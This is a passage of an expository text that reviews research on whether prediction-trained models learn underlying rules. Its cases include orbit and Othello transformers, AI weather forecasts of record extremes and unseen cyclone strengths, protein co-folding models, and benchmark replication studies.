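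They found the same contrast in Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. One transformer was trained on championship games and another on random legal games, and both always played legally when no moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the transformer trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, and the one trained on random games completed 97%. This fits the theorem that an agent successful across enough changes must have learned a model of its environment, since only the transformer with the more varied training came close to the true rules.

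### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain why they move that way. Newton's laws imply Kepler's ellipses and also cover much that Kepler's account does not, such as the force on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

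They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems kept out of training (R² > 0.9999). Compared with guessing that the planet stays where it is, the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

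In Newton's theory, the next position depends on a state made up of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model that relies on this state should use it when it learns something new from a few examples. A learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another is its inductive bias, and the researchers call their test an inductive bias probe. It has five steps:

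1. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the answer is a different simple function of the true state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new data.
3. Have all 100 copies predict answers for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' answers are.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two patterns.

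The probe checks whether the transformer treats two inputs alike when the oracle does, rather than scoring accuracy, because 100 examples are consistent with many functions. The transformer mostly failed this check, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer could predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for a planet and star with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They scaled the force vectors so that the longest in each orbit had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct vector then points at the sun, and its length is proportional to 1/r². The transformer predicted these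 vectors poorly, while an oracle given the true state predicted them well from the same examples.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on each of five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was the law of gravity. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five don't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

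The five formulas show that the transformer's force predictions followed no stable law, but they don't show that the network contains five laws. The search could combine sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, and when predictions follow no law, it returns whatever formula happens to fit the sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates as if it contained five laws.

The task may also have been impossible. In these simulations the star hardly moves, so a planet's own mass leaves almost no trace in the recorded positions, and nobody could calculate the force from them alone. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose joint motion does reveal both masses. The probe gave nearly the same result, and the search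 returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which leaves out the second mass and falls exponentially with distance instead of following the inverse-square law.

### Legal moves and whole boards

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on Othello and on a much simpler world, where a marker moves left or right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. For each small dataset, they randomly labeled every state 0 or 1. One score measures whether the fine-tuned model gives the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state, and the other measures whether it tells different states apart. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

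Across five types of network, scores on the line were high when it had two positions and fell as the number of positions increased. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating inputs with the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. In Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62, although the move it ranked highest was legal more than 99% of the time. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 when fine-tuned on the same small datasets, so learning to predict moves had not made the network generalise by board position.

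The researchers then tested what the networks did respond to. They fine-tuned one to output the whole board, and found that even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the real one. They also split the second score by whether the boards to be told apart had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. All five types of network showed this gap, in Othello and on the line. The networks seem to keep mainly what the next move requires, though a score of 0.46 means that they keep some other information too.

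Other researchers have found that such models represent the board internally. Othello-GPT is an earlier transformer trained on random legal Othello games. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested it with linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a fact from a network's internal values. The probes were only 74.5% accurate when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 98.6% accurate when classifying them as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work that found that changing this internal board also changes the model's moves. So a network can represent the board even when fine-tuning on a new task makes little use of that representation.

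*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why the internal board is uneven. Training can improve a network's representation of a square for three reasons: the square affects the next move, a later prediction uses the representation, or the network reuses what it learned from other positions where the square did matter. The first reason doesn't apply to squares that have no effect on the next legal moves, and networks represented those squares less accurately than the others. This explanation lets us predict which parts of the board will be least reliable.

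### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how it represented position. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, starting from random values, so neighbouring bins had unrelated codes until training brought them together. Liu and colleagues found that the published model's codes gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86. Since the force depends on distance, they considered this inaccuracy enough to prevent the network from learning Newton's law.

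They made three changes on a simpler set of simulated orbits around a single fixed star:

- They gave the transformer the coordinates as plain numbers.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Otherwise, when the model built a long forecast from its own outputs, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away.
- They limited how many past positions the model could use to two.

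The third change comes from the form of Newton's law. If the time step Δt is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the star. With only two positions to work from, a model needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict well. Linear probes recovered the force from this model with an R² of about 0.999, and from one that used 100 positions with about 0.9. For the shape of the ellipse the order was reversed, at about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100. Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

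The Keplerian model made better forecasts, so anyone choosing by test error would have picked it over the model that represents the force. The researchers knew that two positions was the right limit because they already knew Newton's law. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so their probes show that the force can be read from inside the network, but not that the network would use it for a new task.

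Liu and colleagues tested both models only on orbits from the same ranges of size and elongation as the training orbits. For each orbit, the models received 50 positions and predicted the next 50. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a model that has learned the mechanism will generalise to radically new cases.

The two models should differ if something knocked a planet off course. The Newtonian model could follow the new path once its last two positions both came from after the knock, while the Keplerian model would be fitting one ellipse to points from two different orbits. Both should fail if the star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape, but the Newtonian model would go on predicting the circle. It learned the pull of one star of fixed mass, not how that pull depends on mass. The planet's speed can be calculated from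 two positions, but the strength of the star's pull can't.

### Tests with changed physics

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions after training. They trained transformers of about the same size as the original orbit model on 100,000 simulated orbits, and gave some of them extra physical guidance. One version used positions relative to the star and an added training goal based on how the planet's representation changes from one moment to the next. They then fine-tuned each model on 25 force values per orbit and measured how closely the directions of its predicted force arrows matched the true ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 means the predicted arrows are on average at right angles to the true ones.

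The guided version scored 0.54 and the plain transformer 0.34. On more elongated orbits, with no further fine-tuning, the scores were 0.51 and 0.31, and with a star twice as heavy they were 0.41 and 0.27. The guided model scored higher in all three tests, but a score of 0.54 corresponds to arrows about 57 degrees off. These results come from one training run, and the elongated orbits were still within the range of the training data.

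The study also shows that the best model under ordinary conditions need not be the best when conditions change. Another version, which calculates how pairs of bodies move relative to each other, had less than half the guided model's position error on ordinary test orbits, but the guided model did better on very elongated orbits and on longer forecasts. The researchers tested only 16 systems with three training runs on the ordinary orbits, and results varied a lot between runs.

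In another experiment, Christou and colleagues used a model that forecasts a pendulum's motion from observations of its swing, using equations whose general form they supplied. Its error in acceleration was 0.41 on the pendulum it had trained on, 1.65 when they doubled the mass and 2.74 when they lengthened the rod. A model without the equations had an error of about 10 in all three cases. The equations helped throughout, but the error still rose almost sevenfold with the longer rod because the model was not given the new length, which a physicist using the same equations would measure.

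Some models trained only to predict do extrapolate to rules they haven't seen. The logistic map takes a number x to r × x × (1 − x), and its long-run behaviour changes from steady to chaotic as r rises. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested a transformer at values of r outside its training range. The rule it had learned was off by at most 0.041, on a scale where x runs from 0 to 1, but its response to changes in r was wrong by about a fifth. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), small transformers trained on one physical system could forecast a different one, and the researchers related the error to the statistical distance between the two systems. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned the rule.

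### What retraining a model can reveal

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the probe measures the network after a little more training on a new task. Someone who uses the orbit model to forecast orbits never fine-tunes it, and a poor result on the force test doesn't make those forecasts worse. The detour experiments are closer to ordinary use because the researchers did not train the model further and changed only its situation.

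How much of its earlier learning the network keeps depends on the new task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this with clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value. A network trained with wrap-around values of 33, 145 and 194 can reuse what it has learned for 55, which shares factors with two of them, but may have to learn something new for 49, which shares none. A bad probe result could mean that the network lacks the right state, or that brief fine-tuning didn't find it.

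The Othello scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for treating identical boards alike and 0.36 for telling different boards apart. With 500, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. Neither pair is the network's true inductive bias, so comparisons between networks are meaningful only if all of them are tested with the same procedure.

It would help to know whether the probe predicts anything that users care about. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new Othello tasks, such as saying whether black or white has more tiles. The transformer that had learned to predict moves got 95.6% right on that task, compared with 75.4% for one without that training, so it had learned a lot about the board that was useful elsewhere. They report that networks with better probe scores also did better on the new tasks, with correlations for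 accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. But they give these figures without a sign, and recalculating them from the published scores gives negative correlations of almost the same size. Their combined score divides the first probe score by one minus the second. An untrained network of an older type gets by far the highest combined score, about 23, because it tells almost all boards apart, yet it has the lowest accuracy on two of the three tasks and nearly the lowest on the other. The table therefore gives no evidence that networks with better combined scores do better on new tasks.

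Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, give better support for the general idea. They trained transformers on the Rubik's Cube and found that the networks whose internal values best revealed the cube's state gained the most from later training, especially on harder positions.

Whether these results apply to large language models is less clear. The orbit transformer is far smaller than current systems and was trained only on coordinates, while Newton's law appears many times in a language model's training data. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used no fine-tuning,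 and stronger models have appeared since. Still, it suggests that having the right law in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers.

The small experiments are strongest as counterexamples. A single network that predicts orbits almost perfectly but can't work out the force refutes the claim that such prediction requires Newton's law, however small the network is. The experiments don't show how often larger models predict well without learning the true rule. The probe is also hard to apply where the answer would matter most, because researchers need to know the true state to build its datasets and oracle. To run it on the tumour detector, they would first need to know which features of the tissue make a patch cancerous.

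## Weather and protein models tested on cases kept out of their training

Researchers can compare a trained weather model with one built on known physics by having both forecast the same days and checking which came closer to the observed weather. The comparison is less tidy than the one with simulated orbits because nobody has the exact rules of the atmosphere, only equations that describe it well and approximations for the rest.

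### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each cell will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading ones. Its HRES model makes a single detailed run, while its ensemble makes 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. The spread among those 50 runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

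AI weather models learn from past weather to predict the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, and they make longer forecasts by feeding their output back in. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics-based model helped to produce, so they depend partly on physics even when they contain no physical equations.

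AI models now usually forecast ordinary weather better than numerical models do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of temperature over land throughout 2022, using a measure that compares the whole range of forecast temperatures with the one that occurred. Three days ahead, the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2 had 25% less error than ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast, another AI ensemble, had 17% less. Once trained, AI models are also 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical models.

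Forecasting centres have begun to use AI weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites ECMWF's 2025 announcement that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, had become operational. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, reports that their system has run live since June 2025 and that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center quickly adopted it. An instrumentalist can fairly say that forecasters adopted these systems because the models predicted well, and that nobody needed to explain them first.

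### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when a storm is stronger than anything a model has seen. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the record. The researchers created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They made five training sets from ERA5 snapshots of the globe:

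- every snapshot from 1979 to 2015;
- only the snapshots in which sea-level pressure stayed above 988 hectopascals (hPa) throughout the tropics, which leaves out a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes;
- a set of the same size that leaves out snapshots at random but keeps all the strong storms;
- a set without the strong storms of the Western Pacific;
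- a set without those of the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting points, for 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The networks trained on strong storms forecast this about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts brought the pressure below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Over all 20 storms, the storms in these networks' forecasts again stopped deepening soon after passing 988 hPa, the limit of the training data. If a storm was already beyond that limit when a forecast began,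 the networks forecast that it would weaken.

The usual scores didn't reveal the problem. The networks trained with and without strong storms were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The training set with a random quarter missing shows that having less data didn't cause the failure. Breiman found with his small networks that models with the same test error can disagree elsewhere, and in this real-world case they disagreed about whether a hurricane would become catastrophic.

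### Strong storms in unfamiliar places

The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better there. They forecast intensification for every storm tested in that ocean, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as those trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

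All the networks had trained on storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of Category 5 cyclones, but the networks trained without strong tropical cyclones still failed on them. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when vapour condenses in rising moist air, so the relation between pressure and wind differs. A network can therefore learn from examples from elsewhere if the same process produced them, and a meteorologist can use an explanation of that process to partly predict which examples will help, without examining the network's internal workings.

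In April 2024, rain from a storm around Dubai reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether GraphCast had extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai or had learned from heavier rain elsewhere, which they call translocation. They capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data. The new version forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although it still got the wind and pressure pattern right and its global accuracy hardly changed.

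This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learned from other places to Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast couldn't have extrapolated, because capping the rain also wrongly teaches the model that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. The FourCastNet experiment avoided this by leaving the strong storms out. Sun and colleagues also found that GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five of the heaviest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Such events were rare but not new to it, so a failure to extrapolate can't explain all of its trouble with extremes. Another cause is that neural networks tend to smooth out small, sharp features, where heavy rain is concentrated.

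According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse than them on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on events that really happened. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (One hot spell can break records at many neighbouring places, so these are not that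 many separate events.)

Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three AI models tested forecast wind better. But on the record-breaking cases, HRES beat all three at almost every range. The pattern was the same in 2018, though the researchers had no Fuxi forecasts for that year. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and attribute it to a lack of physical principles that would let the models extrapolate.

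That explanation fits the FourCastNet experiment, but Wessel and colleagues offer another. The AI models in this comparison each give one number, and developers trained them to minimise the average squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and the temperature in two days has a one-in-five chance of being 40°C and will otherwise be 35°C. The best forecast is then 36°C, so a perfect model of this kind would never forecast a record, though one happens a fifth of the time. A single run of a physical model gives either 35°C or 40°C, so it can forecast records as often as they occur.

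One result of the record test supports them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year, and it underestimated the records in the same way. Because the fine-tuning data included the record heat, this underestimate is not a failure of extrapolation.

The averaging argument doesn't explain everything, though. In the example, a physical run that picked 35 or 40 at random with the right odds would average 36 on the days that reached 40, like the AI forecast, and its squared errors would be larger. HRES had smaller average errors and smaller squared errors than the AI models. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES lay above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time, so it either uses information that the ensemble average lacks or tends towards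 extreme forecasts.

### Comparing ranges with ranges

It is fairer to compare ensembles with other ensembles. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat in 2022, with records defined from 1979 to 2017 for each place, month and hour. They included ECMWF's ensemble both uncorrected and after a standard statistical correction fitted on its past errors. The table gives their results for record heat. The improvement is in the accuracy of the forecast probability of a record three days ahead, compared with the uncorrected ensemble. The second column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so 1 is ideal. The last column is the share of records hotter than every run in the ensemble, at forecast ranges from 12 hours to five days.

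| Forecast | Improvement | Records observed ÷ forecast | Records above every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles did better on every continent, although GenCast's advantage on records nearly vanished in Australia. The instrumentalist has the stronger argument for this task, and the claim that only physics can forecast records is wrong as a general statement. But these records are local. London was hotter in July 2022 than in any July from 1979 to 2017, though that heat would have been ordinary in many other places in the AI models' training data. Success on such cases fits the cyclone results, where FourCastNet could apply what it learned in one ocean to another and failed only on storms of a strength missing from its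 training data for every ocean. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. The results also cover only one year and one variable, temperature, which is smoother than rain or wind.

Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's on tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF did. However, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both made the strongest winds too weak, while ECMWF's stayed within 10% of the reference. Both AI models nearly reproduced the relationship between pressure and wind, in which stronger storms have lower pressure, although nobody had built it into them. The rank correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

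### What the physical models get wrong

The physics-based model in comparisons like these only approximates the atmosphere's laws. ECMWF's ensemble predicted about two-thirds as many heat records as occurred, because its runs were too cool and too similar to each other. Its equations of motion are sound, but its grid is too coarse for many processes, such as the mixing of air near the ground on still nights, so modellers approximate them. A simple correction that did not account for the causes of the errors removed much of the problem, although the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. Comparing an AI model with the uncorrected ensemble therefore gives little evidence of whether the AI model has learned the atmosphere's laws or, if it loses, whether missing physics is the reason.

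The reference data have approximations too. Wessel and colleagues checked heat records against both ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES. Of about 1.1 million cases that count as records in either, fewer than 30% count in both. Models that developers had fine-tuned on the HRES data clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against those data, but lost some comparisons when scored against ERA5. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse. The researchers therefore also scored the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better than ECMWF's on records, by a smaller margin of 7% to 19%. They still missed about half the records entirely, while ECMWF's missed 62–63%.

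ERA5 also makes tropical cyclones weaker than they are, so a network trained on it learns storms that are too mild, and testing the network against ERA5 may not reveal the error. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after fine-tuning on other data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and run their whole experiment on ERA5 data, which has fewer Category 5 storms than reality. This doesn't undermine their conclusion about unseen strength, because "unseen" means absent from the network's training data.

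### Drug molecules in altered proteins

AlphaFold 2, the main example in the no-miracles argument for AI, predicts the shape of a protein alone. Its successor AlphaFold 3 and similar systems, called co-folding models, predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it, such as a drug. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that on a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% when given the part of the protein where the molecule binds.

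A drug binds to a protein because its shape fits the binding pocket and the pocket's atoms attract it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins and molecules in ways that should change how they bind, including changes to a binding site that should stop the drug from binding, and checked whether the models' predictions changed accordingly. They report notable departures from expected physical and chemical behavior, and suggest that the models may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of their training data instead of the general rule.

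The logic is similar to that of the taxi detours. A model that predicts a molecule's position from the forces holding it there should change its prediction when those forces are removed, while a model that relies on how similar molecules usually sit in similar proteins would not be expected to. The models do have to place the molecule somewhere, since users ask for a structure that contains it, and their training structures mostly show molecules that bind. Their failure on sites that no longer bind may therefore partly reflect that they were never trained to predict whether a molecule binds. The failure still matters to chemists, who often want to know whether a small change to a protein will stop a drug from working.

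### Accuracy as similarity falls

Other tests use real complexes, unaltered, to measure how accuracy depends on similarity to the training structures. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depended strongly on this similarity by every measure of success the researchers used. When a prediction was wrong, the model had either never generated the correct position or had generated it and ranked another above it. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes the same link between similarity and accuracy on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. The benchmark's designers scored each bound molecule by how closely its position and shape match one in the training set. The paper also notes that each complex gets only one similarity score, so the benchmark can't show whether a particular prediction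 copies a training structure.

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that predictions of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein were more accurate when the protein's family was more familiar from training, while the molecule's similarity to training molecules made no detectable difference. A test that excludes familiar molecules but not familiar proteins would therefore overstate such a model's accuracy on unfamiliar protein families.

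Proteins that switch between two shapes give a sharper test, because a model that has learned what holds proteins together should find both. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) recounts that AlphaFold, given about 300,000 attempts, found the second shape for 35% of 92 such proteins when that shape was in its training set, and for one of seven when it was not. Seven proteins are too few to show much on their own, since a model with a true success rate of 35% would succeed on one or none of them about 23% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers retrained without the second shapes. It systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was not in its training set.

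*SigmaDock* (2025), however, notes that AlphaFold 3's published accuracy falls as similarity between test and training proteins rises, the opposite of what memorization would produce. This comparison may not be a sound test of memorization because it uses sequence similarity, and the binding pocket or the molecule can closely resemble training examples even when the protein sequences differ. Its overall average also doesn't match the one that AlphaFold 3's developers reported, which is another reason for doubt.

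### Learned parts inside a physical model

Learned models can fail beyond the range of their data, and physical models rely on approximations, so combining the two is a natural step. The best-known attempt in weather is NeuralGCM, a physics-based model of the atmosphere that uses learned components for processes its grid is too coarse to calculate. Zhang and colleagues recommend hybrids of this kind for extremes but didn't test one. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids forecast unseen storms better until this has been tested, because hybrids don't address the shortage of examples.

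Hybrid models may not accurately predict tropical cyclones stronger than those they trained on. The equations for moving air hold at any wind speed, but a tropical cyclone gets its power from vapour condensing in clouds smaller than the grid, a process these models learn. A learned part trained only on weaker storms would have to extrapolate the process that gives stronger storms their extra power. Similarly, in Christou and colleagues' pendulum experiment, supplying the equations helped greatly, but the error still rose when the rod changed.

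Adding a physical rule to a learned model has its own uncertainty. In a mature cyclone, the inward pull of pressure balances two outward forces, centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. ERA5's storms obey this rule. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's don't, within about 200 km of the centre, and that the version trained on all the data breaks it about as badly as the version without strong storms. So the network that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well was no more faithful to the physics than the one that failed, and forcing both to obey the rule might not help with unseen strength. The researchers see more promise in using physics to make the missing data, by simulating strong storms and adding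 them to the training set, although they caution that the simulated storms would need realistic surroundings. WeatherNext Cyclones took a related route, training on a dedicated database of observed cyclones as well as on global data. Its developers report better forecasts of intensity than those of specialized regional models that calculate storms on much finer grids.

In drug discovery, chemists have already found new molecules by combining protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2 with physics-inspired formulas for estimating which molecules would fit them. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, retrospective tests had suggested that the predicted shapes were worse for this than experimentally determined ones. But when researchers searched for new molecules with both and tested the candidates in the laboratory, the two gave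 similar numbers of hits of similar quality. The formulas are rough, and the outcome depended on the laboratory tests, a second check that a forecaster deciding whether to evacuate a coast doesn't have.

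## Benchmark scores compared with results on new test sets

Researchers can give a benchmark score a second check too, by collecting a new test set and running the old models on it.

### ImageNet, collected twice

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 classes. Developers tried out new ideas on the same test photographs for almost a decade, so their scores might partly have reflected quirks of those photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They drew the photographs from the same source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from roughly the same years, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes.

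Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But the models kept almost the same order, and on ImageNet a single line came close to giving each model's new accuracy from its old one (both in per cent):

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Value on the line |
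|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |

Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point. The newest models lost the least, although they had the most tuning behind them and should have lost the most if developers had fitted them to the old photographs. On CIFAR-10 the best model lost 2.9 points, while one of the weakest, an older method, lost 12.5. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest images in their pool, the models got almost exactly their original scores. So two teams can follow the same written procedure and end up with test sets on which the same model's accuracy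 differs by more than ten points.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked in *Accuracy on the Line* whether the pattern holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different source.

They plotted the results on a probit scale, because a straight line in plain percentages would eventually run past 0% or 100%. The scale converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a hypothetical shift lowered every model by half a unit, a model with 84% accuracy would fall to 69%, while one with 98% would fall only to 93%.

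R² measures how closely the models followed the line:

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-created CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | The re-created ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
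| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

The linear relation between models' accuracy on the original and new test sets is the best evidence instrumentalists have for relying on predictive success outside the tested domain. Someone who has tested a few dozen models on both sets can fit the line and use it to predict another model's accuracy on the new set from its original score, without knowing how the model works or why the line exists. Nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks work very differently, yet on CIFAR-10 they fall on the same line. Formal bounds on error under a shift are much looser than these predictions and would allow almost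 any result.

But fitting the line requires labelled cases from the new distribution. Without them, a high score is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. A model with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 lost 3 points, and one with 82.9% on ImageNet lost 11. Only the models' ranking carries over, but it can also hold on other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of 16 ImageNet models whose ranking stayed nearly the same on other image-classification tasks. They also cite a study in which six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when trained on a quite different set of images.

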